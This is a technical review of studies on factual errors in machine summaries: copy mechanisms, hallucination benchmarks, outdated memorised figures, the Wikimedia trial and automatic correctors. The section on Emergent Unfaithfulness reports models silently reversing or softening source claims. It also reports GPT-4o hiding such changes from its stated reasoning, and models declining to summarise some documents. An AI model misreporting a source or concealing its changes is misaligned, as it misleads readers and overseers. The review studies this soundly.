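Fecht and colleagues measured how many words in their German summaries also occurred in the article. All three versions of their model used CopyNet and differed only in how they represented the words they read. The first learned its representations from scratch, the second started from pretrained German word vectors, and the third also used BERT.

| Summaries | Words also in the article | Unknown-word placeholders | ROUGE-1 |
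|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 73.5% | 11.0% | 27.4 |
| German word vectors | 74.1% | 12.7% | 29.2 |
| Word vectors and BERT | 78.9% | 3.6% | 38.5 |
| References | 72.5% | 0% | |

Given the average lengths of the summaries, the first two versions wrote about 2.4 placeholders per summary and the third about 0.9. All three used the same copy mechanism but differed in how well the model processed the article, so a pointer probably helps only as far as the model can identify the right place to copy from.

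The first column, which Fecht and colleagues call the copy rate, doesn't measure how often the model used its copy mechanism. Common words such as *ist* and *der* count as copied if they occur anywhere in the article, even if the model generated them. The rate also doesn't measure whether a word is correct. The version with BERT had the highest copy rate, and it was the one that gave the ice hockey player Miroslav Lazo the wrong year and club.

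Two related works compare a German model with and without copying. In *Abstractive Text Summarization based on Language Model Conditioning and Locality Modeling* (2020), Aksenov, Moreno-Schneider and colleagues trained small Transformers on 90,000 German Wikipedia articles from the SwissText competition. Aksenov's master's thesis, *Abstractive Text Summarization with Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, gives more of the results, including those with beam search. Adding a pointer-generator changed the ROUGE-1 scores as follows.

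| Articles | Beam search | Without copying | With copying | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Wikipedia | No | 36.4 | 39.4 | 3.0 |
| German Wikipedia | Yes | 37.4 | 40.6 | 3.2 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | No | 24.8 | 32.0 | 7.1 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | Yes | 25.0 | 36.0 | 11.0 |

This comparison is fairer than the one with See and colleagues' baseline, because these models build words from fragments. Copying still helped, so its benefit wasn't limited to unknown words. The gain was much smaller on Wikipedia than on news. One reason may be that German leads are formulaic. A model can score well on an opening such as "is a German politician" without copying anything, which leaves less for copying to improve.

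The English baseline was again weak. It scored 24.8, well below the 31.3 of See and colleagues' model without copying, probably in part because its encoder and decoder had only three layers each. In German, adding BERT to the encoder helped more than copying did. When Aksenov and colleagues added BERT to the model without copying, ROUGE-1 rose from 36.4 to 44.0, compared with 39.4 for copying without BERT.

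More surprisingly, they report in a footnote that their larger German model with both BERT and copying scored 42.6, while a smaller model without copying scored 45.1. They leave this for future work. Because the models differ in size, the result doesn't prove that copying did harm, but it casts doubt on whether copying still helped once the model used BERT.

All of these scores measure overlap with the reference. In the tests that isolate copying, Aksenov and colleagues computed ROUGE on word fragments, which makes it even less sensitive to wrong figures. If a year is split into two fragments and the model gets only the first right, that match still raises the score.

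They checked only one English news article by hand. It described a computer that could "collate meteorological information", which one of the Transformers changed to "collateological information". The model had apparently started one word and continued with the end of the next. This kind of error would be harder to notice in a population figure.

None of these German studies compared factual errors between models that differed only in whether they could copy. Aksenov varied only the copy mechanism but measured ROUGE rather than factual errors. Every version that Fecht and colleagues tested had a copy mechanism, as did Frefel's three models, which gave the wrong location for a politician, a willow and a district. Those errors show that copying doesn't guarantee a correct location, but without an otherwise identical model that can't copy, we can't tell whether copying made them rarer.

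A suitable test would not be hard to run. A researcher would train the same fragment-based model twice on the same cleaned pairs, once with a pointer and once without, and have someone who doesn't know which model wrote each summary check every date, place and quantity. The checker should count intrinsic and extrinsic errors separately, since copying could reduce one kind and increase the other. The test would need about 435 items from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent. At three items per summary, that is 145 summaries per model, or somewhat more if errors cluster.

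## Copying and invented figures in current language models

Current large language models usually copy names and figures from an article correctly without a pointer mechanism, but they still add content the source doesn't support. In a large test from late 2025, the best model did so in 3.3 per cent of its summaries, and several of the best-known models did so in more than 10 per cent.

### Error rates when the model has the text

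The test comes from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on topics including medicine, law, sports and politics, the longest of them 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs the model to use only the passage, draw no inferences and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Its detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, reached 13.6 per cent.

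These are rates per summary. If a summary contains ten statements and the errors are independent, an error rate of 13.6 per cent per summary corresponds to about 1.5 per cent per statement, and 3.3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The rates rose with the length and difficulty of the article. One of Vectara's examples of a difficult text is a reference manual that explains which pins control how a chip starts up. An encyclopedia article on a small town is short and plain by comparison, so it should be among the easier texts. Vectara breaks its results down by subject, length and difficulty but not by type of error, so they don't show how many errors were wrong figures.

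The detector also makes mistakes, but it flagged only about 3.3 per cent of Flash-Lite's summaries, so its false alarm rate on them is at most about 3.3 per cent. If the same limit holds for Gemini 3 Pro, at least a tenth of that model's summaries contained something unsupported. The limit may not hold, because a model that rewords more could set off more false alarms.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers write that both specialised detectors and language models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes their remedy, which is to show the judge a few other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations people found in them, before it judges a new one. The judge's verdicts then agree much more closely with human labels, but people must first annotate several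 summaries of every test article.

Additions also seem to be the main problem in summaries of clinical trial results, which are full of figures. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write a total of 1,800 summaries of the results of 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models.

### Tests of recall measure something else

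Some widely quoted hallucination rates come from tests in which the model has no text to work from. These rates are a poor guide to errors in summarising, as a benchmark with both kinds of test shows. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on requests about a supplied document, such as summarising it or answering a question from it, with an instruction to use nothing else. It also gave the models 2,104 short questions to answer from memory. Wikipedia contains the answer to every question, and some answers are figures, such as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene.

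| Model | Accuracy with a document | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Across all 15 models, the rankings from memory and with a document have a correlation of only 0.28. OpenAI's o3 did nearly twice as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash from memory but about half as well with a document. Gemini 3 Pro was 13 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory and 5 points worse with a document. Performance from memory is therefore a poor basis for choosing a summariser.

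The scores with a document are much lower than Vectara's results would suggest. The requests were harder and called for long answers, which leave more room for error. Google researchers built the benchmark, and Google's models took three of the top four places with a document, so the exact order deserves some caution. The scores from memory are low partly because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly.

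The Wikipedia questions in HalluLens also test recall, in models from 2024. Bang and colleagues had a language model write 5,000 short questions from randomly chosen Wikipedia sections. GPT-4o declined to answer 4 per cent of them and got 45 per cent of the rest wrong, while Llama 3.1 405B declined more than half and got 27 per cent of the rest wrong. The researchers also asked about animals, products and other things that do not exist. GPT-4o accepted them as real 42 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 7 per cent of the time.

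An article normally gives the figures that a summary needs, so GPT-4o's 45 per cent error rate doesn't apply to summaries in general. It is relevant when the article lacks a figure. If the text on Harnau has lost its table and a model supplies an area anyway, that area is about as reliable as an answer in HalluLens, and probably less reliable for a small town.

### How a Transformer copies without a pointer

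A pointer-generator has a separate formula for copying, while attention heads in an ordinary Transformer learn to copy during training on general text, because a name or phrase that has occurred once in a document is likely to occur again. Researchers call these induction heads, and they work in pairs. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. A head in a later layer compares this information with the token the model has just written. Where the two match, it raises the score of the token at that position, which is the one that followed the same token earlier in the text.

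Suppose a model is summarising the original Harnau article and has just written "founded in". The word "in" occurs four times in the article, before "1342", "1407", "the province of Westmark" and "the village of Lind". An attention head that matches only this word gives each position a quarter of its attention. Heads that use more of the context do better. If the mention of the founding adds 2 to the first position's score, that position gets about 0.71 of the attention and the others about 0.10 each.

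After the model has written the first digits of a year, the rest are easier to copy. If it splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, 1342 becomes "134" and "2". Once the model has written "134", only one place in the article matches, and "2" follows there. Induction heads should therefore be better at finishing a number than at choosing which one to start. CopyNet had the same weakness in 2016. It reproduced strings of symbols well but often picked the wrong one of two strings.

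*Mixing Mechanisms* found that language models also use an item's position and a direct pointer to it when they retrieve it from the context. All of these mechanisms compete with memory, because the network scores each possible next token by adding a copying head's output to many other contributions, some of which carry what the model learned in training. A Transformer has no equivalent of a pointer-generator's generation probability, so a developer can't read off whether a figure came from the article or from memory, and can't simply limit generation in favor of copying.

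An experiment from 2024 suggests that weakening a model can shift this balance towards the source. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues removed the half of the weights that seemed least important from several open models. They compared the pruned models' summaries with those of the intact models on five collections of news, legal and medical texts. The pruned models hallucinated less, and their summaries shared more words with the source. Pruning also made the models slightly worse at language in general. For example, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.49 to about 7.9.

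Chrysostomou and colleagues think the pruned models depend more on the source document. That would make sense if pruning damages memory more than copying, but they removed weights throughout the network, so we can't tell from their experiment which parts mattered. The higher overlap between summary and source could also inflate the pruned models' scores. One of the automatic measures checks whether each sentence of the summary follows from a sentence in the source, which is easy to confirm when the two are nearly identical.

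### When the article has changed since training

Competition between memorized and copied figures is a particular problem for encyclopedia articles, because the model has probably seen an older version of the article in training. Suppose Harnau had 8,460 inhabitants when the developer collected the training data, but the population has since grown to 9,100 and an editor has updated the article. When the model writes the population in a summary, copying adds 3.0 to the score of 9,100, and memory adds 3.1 to the score of 8,460. If the scores are otherwise equal, the old figure is $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times as probable as the new one, for example 0.50 against 0.45. The summary then gives 8,460, which no longer appears in the article.

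This error counts as intrinsic in studies that sort errors by contradiction, because the article now gives 9,100, but an auditor who sorts by origin would call it extrinsic, because the old figure came from outside the article. Someone who checks the figure on another website may well find the old population and mark it correct. The model can also mix the two figures. If it copies "9," from the article and takes the remaining digits from the old figure it learned in training, it writes 9,460.

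A model memorizes the population of Berlin more strongly than that of a village, because Berlin's figure appears in many training texts and the village's perhaps in only one. It is therefore more likely to repeat an old figure for Berlin.

The best evidence on how often models follow their memory instead of the source text comes from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differ only in the claim, which agrees with the models' memory in one and contradicts it in the other. For instance, one document has the Earth orbiting the Sun, and the other has the Sun orbiting the Earth. Other pairs contain figures, such as 21 (correct) and 5 (incorrect) for an integral. The researchers had 22 versions of various models summarise all the documents,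 and another model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. Its judgements matched the majority of five human judges on every item in a sample of 100.

| Model | Faithful when it agrees | Faithful when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% |

The first column shows how well these models can report a short text. The second column overstates the danger for an encyclopedia, because about four in ten of the document pairs concern dangerous health advice, false science or prejudice against groups of people, which developers train models to handle carefully. Claude Sonnet reversed the claim in only about 1 per cent of the offending documents and declined to summarise nearly half of them, and a refusal is easier to notice than an outdated population figure.

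The documents on plain facts and mathematics are a better guide. In a variant of the test, Zahraei and colleagues had 19 open model versions answer a question about each document in one sentence. On these documents, the models' faithfulness was on average 9.5 points lower when they disagreed with the text. The drop was 30.6 points on the dangerous and prejudiced claims, and 0.5 points on contested questions, where the models had no firm belief. Memory therefore seems to interfere mainly where the models have firm beliefs, which fits the difference between Berlin and a village.

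In another variant, the models wrote out their reasoning before the summary. On about a third of the 52 false factual claims, GPT-4o reversed or softened the claim in its summary without mentioning the change in its reasoning, where it discussed matters such as structure or style. On 18 per cent of the false mathematical claims, it solved the problem itself and reported its own answer. Such summaries are factual but unfaithful, and they mislead readers who want to know what the document contains.

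Safety training doesn't explain these cases. Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model with and without safety examples. Without them, it was more faithful to dangerous claims but slightly less faithful to false facts and mathematics. The researchers attribute the factual errors to the model's own knowledge. Larger models also did worse. In the main test, the gap between the two kinds of document was 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 points for the 70B version, probably in part because the larger model has more stored knowledge and higher confidence in it.

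An updated population is more plausible than these claims, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, because populations change all the time. The old figure should therefore cause fewer errors than the 9.5 points suggest. But a model can still write the old figure when the new one is plausible. In the tests with BART, the summariser changed people's nationality because of their names, although nothing about the biographies was implausible. The simplest test would be to collect articles that editors updated after a model's training, have the model summarise them, and count how often the old figure appears.

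The form of the error may also differ in real texts. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarise 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Between 37 and 46 per cent of the summaries were unfaithful under a plain prompt, but the models mostly weakened the claims, such as by changing "confirmed" to "suggests". Only 2 of 4,592 summaries reversed a claim with no sign of the change. A population figure is hard to weaken in this way, so this result may not carry over.

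### Prompts, quotations and retraining

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to stick to the text. Zahraei and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompt for 15 models, which raised faithfulness to the disagreeing documents by a median of 8.8 points. GPT-4o gained 17.5 points, but five models got worse. Gemma 3 12B shows how this can happen. It had often reported a claim correctly and then added a separate note that the claim was wrong, which the researchers count as faithful. The new instruction prohibited adding any knowledge or opinion of its own, so the model could no longer disagree openly, and its faithfulness on claims about social groups fell by 26 points.

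A prompt for encyclopedia summaries could allow such notes. The summary would give Harnau 9,100 inhabitants, and a separate line would give 8,460 as the figure the model learned in training. An editor could delete that line or use it to check whether someone has vandalised the article.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning first works badly for this task, at least with some models. With it, the gap for Llama 3.1 70B grew from 26 to 41 points. Claude Sonnet reported only 10 per cent of the claims it disagreed with as written, and only 42 per cent of those it agreed with, because it often treated the documents as parody or a thought experiment. The documents look artificial, so the model might not react this way to an ordinary article.

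Asking a model to quote a document doesn't ensure that it will, even though copying might seem safer than summarising. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by asking models for a document's conclusion in nearly the original wording. Most of the open models had their smallest gaps on this task, but Claude Sonnet had a gap of 45 points, the largest in the study. A program can, however, easily compare a quotation with the article afterwards.

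Retraining had a larger effect than most prompts. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs so that the better answer was always a faithful summary of a disagreeing document, and repeated only this stage of training. The gap fell by about half, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This approach could be adapted to figures by pairing a summary that gives the article's current population with one that gives an older population.

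They also altered the internal state of a model, Gemma 3 27B. Its internal states for the two documents of a pair differed almost entirely along one direction in one layer. Removing the component along that direction corrected 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries. In a related test, shifting the model's internal state along the direction raised its faithfulness from 76 to 93 per cent. The first test used only 30 documents, all with the kind of claim that safety training covers, so the direction may have more to do with caution than with memory.

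Giving the model more facts barely improved the faithfulness of the clinical trial summaries. Williams built a system that looked up related facts in a large database drawn from medical papers and gave them to the model. The automatic faithfulness score rose by 0.013. This difference was statistically significant, as even small differences can be with 1,800 baseline summaries, but a reader would hardly notice it.

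### Favouring the article during generation

A developer can also leave the model alone and change how it picks the next word. The method that van der Poel and colleagues tried on BART favours words that the article makes more likely, scoring each word $w$ by

$$\log P(w \mid \text{article}) - \lambda \log P(w \mid \text{no article}).$$

It barely changed BART's results, but a large language model has much more to remember, so the subtraction has more to remove.

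The next table uses made-up numbers to show how the method works and how it can fail. The first pair is for the updated population, and the second is for the founding year, which the model has learned correctly. For simplicity, the table treats each figure as one token and omits the logarithm, so each score is the first probability divided by the second raised to the power $\lambda$.

| Figure | With article | Without article | Score, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | Score, $\lambda$ = 0.5 |
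|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,100 (new population) | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 3.18 |
| 8,460 (old population) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1342 (founding) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 1407 (market rights) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.50 |

Without the method, the model writes the old population and the right year. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, it gets both right. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it gets the population right but dates the founding to 1407, because the formula penalises 1342 as a year the model had memorised. In this example any value between about 0.03 and 0.26 works, but the range depends on the probabilities, which a developer would not know in advance for every figure. The method exchanges one kind of error for another, much as forced copying does in a pointer-generator. The model's memory is often right, and it can help the model choose between two figures in the article.

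Another option is to add a pointer back, as LargePiG does. Suppose the model alone gives the new population, 9,100, a probability of 0.45 and the old one 0.50. Suppose also that the pointer puts 0.9 of its weight on 9,100, and that the final probability is an equal mixture of pointer and model. The new population then gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675. The old one gets only 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, because the article doesn't contain it and the pointer gives it no weight.

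The advantage nearly disappears if the article still mentions the old figure, perhaps in a sentence about the town's growth. If the pointer then puts 0.5 of its weight on 9,100 and 0.4 on 8,460, their total probabilities are 0.475 and 0.45. Articles with a good history section are hard to summarize correctly because the old population is in the source, the model has memorized it, and only the surrounding words show that it is out of date.

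### The Wikimedia trial

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, tried to put machine-written summaries at the top of articles. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia halts AI summaries test after backlash* describes a planned two-week test for mobile readers who opted in. The summaries came from Aya, an open model by the Canadian company Cohere. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Halts AI-Generated Summaries After Editors Warn of Credibility Harm* reports that they carried a yellow "unverified" label, and that the test launched on 2 June and was paused on 11 June.

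The volunteer editors objected almost at once. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". The same editor thought it was excellent that Wikipedia had become known for "sober boringness" and saw no reason to follow Google, which already showed AI summaries. Others worried about errors and bias, and about replacing text that many people had checked with unchecked text.

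Results on current models give some support to the first of these worries. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles. If a model summarised each of them, about 230,000 summaries would contain unsupported content at Vectara's lowest rate, 3.3 per cent, and about 950,000 at Gemini 3 Pro's rate. The rates should be lower for short articles. Zahraei and colleagues tested Aya Expanse 8B and 32B, which were not among the strongest models of 2025. Both reported as written about 96 per cent of the claims they agreed with, but only 82 and 75 per cent of those they disagreed with.

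Most Wikipedia articles already have a summary, called the lead. When a town's population changes, an editor can correct the lead directly. A machine-written summary above it would keep the old figure until someone ran the model again, and the new summary could contain a different error.

The Foundation conceded that it had not consulted the editors enough. According to Particle.news, the Foundation promised to introduce AI features only once editors have a clear process for moderating them.

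## Checking figures before a summary is used

A later check can use the whole sentence, whereas a copy mechanism must select a figure before the rest of the sentence is written. The check can therefore establish that the 1,950 in "Torsau has 1,950 inhabitants" is the town's population in 1910. It also works with a commercial language model that its user can't retrain. But checks make errors too, and some change a correct figure to a wrong one.

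### Choosing among candidates

Beam search produces several candidate summaries, and a program normally outputs the most probable one. HERMAN, a system by Zhao and colleagues, instead picks the candidate whose dates, sums and other quantities best match the article.

To train HERMAN, Zhao and colleagues took the human-written summaries of BBC articles in XSum and labelled their quantities as supported. They made a faulty copy of each summary by swapping in a random quantity of the same type from the article, so a date could only replace a date. For example, if a summary dated Harnau's founding to 1342, a copy that changed the date to 1407 would serve as a negative example. This gave them about 190,000 training examples.

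Zhao and colleagues used two networks to check the quantities in a summary. One encodes the article. The other processes the summary word by word, with attention over the article, and labels each quantity as supported or unsupported. It also estimates the probability that the whole summary is sound. They ranked candidate summaries by the labels and, separately, by this probability, and ranking by the probability worked slightly better.

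HERMAN classified 80 per cent of the test summaries correctly, where guessing would give about 50. But it may have learned the wrong rule from its training examples. Most quantities in XSum's human-written summaries don't occur in the article, yet all are labelled as supported, while every swapped-in quantity does come from the article. A rule that rejected any quantity found in the article would classify all the altered summaries correctly and, by a rough calculation, about 70 per cent of the originals, or 85 per cent overall. An editor needs the opposite rule, and Zhao and colleagues don't report whether HERMAN learned something like the one described here.

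With BART as the summariser, HERMAN replaced the top candidate five times out of six. ROUGE-1 rose only from 44.6 to 44.8, while always choosing the shortest candidate gave 45.4. The shortest candidates contained fewer quantities, however, averaging 0.69 per summary. HERMAN's choices averaged 0.92, compared with 0.89 for BART's own, so HERMAN did not gain by avoiding numbers.

Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that were nearly identical except for one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in 7. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 36 per cent of the time. The other 18 pairs divided evenly.

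In one of the seven, the article was about a man charged with causing the death of a three-year-old girl. The original summary gave her age correctly, but HERMAN replaced that summary with one about a six-year-old. In another, the article said that a bookmaker's shares had fallen "more than 5%". The original summary gave the fall as 6 per cent and the one HERMAN chose by re-ranking gave it as 7, but the article supported neither figure.

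HERMAN did better on an article about savings rates, where it replaced "more than 1,500" cuts in the past year with the correct "more than 1,000". But re-ranking can help only if a candidate has the right figure. Beam search often produces candidates that differ in only a few words, and all of them may have the same wrong year.

The idea still works with language models. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports that re-ranking methods made summaries of opposing perspectives more faithful. The other methods tested made them less faithful, including one in which the model revised its own summary.

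### Backing up when no supported word is available

Pinocchio, by King and colleagues, acts earlier, while the model is still generating the summary. At each step it applies eight yes-or-no tests to the most probable next words. A word needs to pass only one, which it can do if the model is confident about it, if it resembles the part of the article that has the most attention, or if it is very common, like "the". If every likely word fails, Pinocchio deletes the last word of each candidate, blocks that path and searches again. After too many such steps, it stops without producing a summary.

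Suppose the area is missing from the article on Harnau, and the model has written "Harnau covers". The model has low confidence in every candidate for the next number, and none of them resembles the text it is attending to, so Pinocchio rejects them all. Pinocchio then deletes "covers", the model generates "has" instead, and 8,460 passes the check. A pointer-generator in the same position has to copy or generate something after "covers".

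The tests are less useful for catching a figure that appears in the article but is used wrongly in the summary. A summariser often assigns a very high probability to a number it copies, and that alone is enough to pass, so Pinocchio could easily accept a summary that gives Lind's population of 1,210 as Harnau's.

Human raters judged 28.7 per cent of BART's XSum summaries fully consistent with the article, and 42.2 per cent of those produced with Pinocchio. King and colleagues also tested descriptions of scientific concepts, using a model trained on Wikipedia introductions and the papers they cite. In that test, Pinocchio raised the fully consistent share from 20.9 to 39.6 per cent. Pinocchio produced no summary for about a quarter of the cases in each test, which raises the percentages, but the number of fully consistent summaries also rose, from 81 to 89 on XSum and from 56 to 82 on the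 scientific concepts. Summaries produced with Pinocchio were slightly less fluent.

Pinocchio produced no summary for 60 per cent of the cases in a larger test set that used Wikipedia introductions as the reference summaries. That might be acceptable for a tool that suggests summaries to editors, but not for one that has to cover every article. King and colleagues also set the thresholds by hand, and the settings that suited BART did not work for PEGASUS.

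### Correcting a finished summary

A corrector reads the article and a finished summary, then writes a new version of the summary. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, trained BART as a corrector using much the same method as HERMAN. They swapped names, numbers, dates or pronouns in 30 per cent of the CNN and *Daily Mail* reference summaries, and BART learned to restore the originals.

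| Summaries | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors | 5,780 | 62% restored exactly |
| Real errors by summarisers | 62 | 11 corrected (18%) |
| Real summaries without errors | 441 | 5 made wrong (1%) |

Across the 503 real summaries, the number with errors fell only from 62 to 56. Cao and colleagues conclude that their artificial errors don't represent the variety of real ones.

Replacing a single word or number can also leave the rest of the sentence wrong. One article reported an attack that killed 147 people, including 142 students, and left 19 in critical condition. The summary read "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition". The corrector changed 147 to 19, the correct number in critical condition, but left "including 142 students" in place.

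In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) tried to make the training errors more realistic. They removed a phrase from a reference summary, had a language model fill the gap, and used its less likely suggestions as errors. They then applied their corrector, FactEdit, to the output of several summarisers, which allows a comparison with copying. The table shows the share of summaries that an automatic checker passed.

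| Summariser | Articles | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder without copying | CNN/*Daily Mail* | 29.7% | 48.0% |
| Pointer-generator | CNN/*Daily Mail* | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| BART | CNN/*Daily Mail* | 72.6% | 78.9% |
| Transformer without copying | XSum | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 0.6% | 32.0% |

On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, correcting summaries from the older model, which can't copy, closed less than a third of its gap to the pointer-generator. Correcting the pointer-generator's summaries lowered their score, because there was little to fix and FactEdit often rewrites good sentences. On XSum, where a pointer-generator mostly writes from its vocabulary, correction helped it about as much as it helped the model that couldn't copy. Copying therefore seems to work better for summaries that stay close to the article, and correction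 for those that rewrite it freely.

The scores are rough. On a second checker, BART's summaries of the same articles fell from 46.3 to 42.3 per cent after correction, and automatic checkers may be more likely to pass copied sentences. In a small test on XSum, two people rated the corrected versions of 20 summaries for accuracy. FactEdit's versions averaged 3.3 out of 5, and those from Cao and colleagues' corrector averaged 3.1.

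### Training on marked errors

Developers can also use the errors they find to retrain the summariser. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark unsupported passages in about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chats, written by four small open language models. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had an unsupported passage in 64 per cent of its summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, compared with 17 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

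They trained the models on the clean summaries as usual and compared three ways of using the faulty ones. Two of these directly lower the probability $p$ of each marked word by adding a term to the loss that training minimizes. The term is $\log p$ for gradient ascent, which reverses the usual loss, and $-\log(1-p)$ for unlikelihood training.

| Probability of the marked word | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood |
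|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

The unlikelihood penalty almost vanishes once the wrong word is improbable. With gradient ascent, the loss has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing it by making the word less likely, even if this damages everything else it has learned. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only when the faulty summaries had a weight of 1 per cent, and at higher weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text. The third method trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on faulty ones, then adds the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's changes.

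On chats, Llama 3.1 8B's average faithfulness score was 4.58 out of 5 after training on clean summaries alone. It rose to 4.64 with gradient ascent, 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with subtraction. GPT-4o both marked the errors and gave these scores, so the models may partly have learned to suit GPT-4o. A second measure, from a separate model, also improved, but a third often got worse. Huang and colleagues don't report results for figures.

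Marking an error also doesn't supply the correction. If 1,210 is marked as wrong in "Harnau has 1,210 inhabitants", training makes 1,210 less likely but doesn't directly make the correct figure, 8,460, more likely. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) addresses this by having the model revise passages that a detector marks as unsupported. The model is then trained to prefer the revised summary to the original.

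### A second language model as checker

A developer can also have another language model check the summariser's output without changing the summariser. In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge sentences from summaries of interviews and meetings. Each model received the other's answers and could change its own. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Interviews | Meetings |
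|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 77.7% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Two copies of Claude | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3% | 80.2% |

A second copy of the same model didn't help, presumably because it tends to make the same errors. A different model helped slightly. The pair picked the one faithful interview summary 92 per cent of the time when there were two unfaithful alternatives, but only 46 per cent of the time when there were four. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include a good one, but it also makes the choice harder.

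Current models detect errors better than earlier ones, but a developer still has to decide how much agreement to require before changing a claim. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a very cautious rule. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat scored each claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (contradicted), and a third model edited the claim only if the average was above 0.5. If one model gives a date 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is exactly 0.5 and the date stays.

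In a test on 100 news summaries, the system left all 43 good ones unchanged. The factual accuracy score for the 57 faulty ones rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100. When Xie and Ni used a different model as the editor, the system made no changes. Three human raters scored the corrected summaries higher than the originals, 4.08 against 3.72 out of 5. This is hard to explain when the system had changed so few of them.

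Xie and Ni's checkers also used Wikipedia and the web. This could cause errors when checking a summary of an encyclopedia article, because an outdated population figure from a website might override the article's figure.

Correcting a text automatically can leave errors in place or add new ones. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) compared two methods that use language models. Human raters still found 15 per cent of the results contradictory after a method that looks up evidence and edits the text, and 32 per cent after one in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of answers to medical questions in which a system corrected 38 of 59 real errors. In 15 other cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error.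 Anyone who tests a corrector should therefore check the final text, including the sentences that were originally right.

### Whether to correct or omit

Deleting a doubtful figure can't introduce a wrong one. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) measured the drawbacks of deletion in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They split 916 texts that a detector had flagged, including 204 summaries, into single claims. A language model estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and any claim below 50 per cent was sent for repair. The last column shows how often another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, found something unsupported in the resulting text.

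| Repair | Claims kept | Texts judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or else delete it | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or else replace or delete it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Two other judges ranked the methods in the same order but disagreed widely on how many texts had errors. After deletion, one found errors in 54 per cent of the texts and the other in 95 per cent. The judges seem too strict, since people had found errors in only 81 per cent of the texts before any repair.

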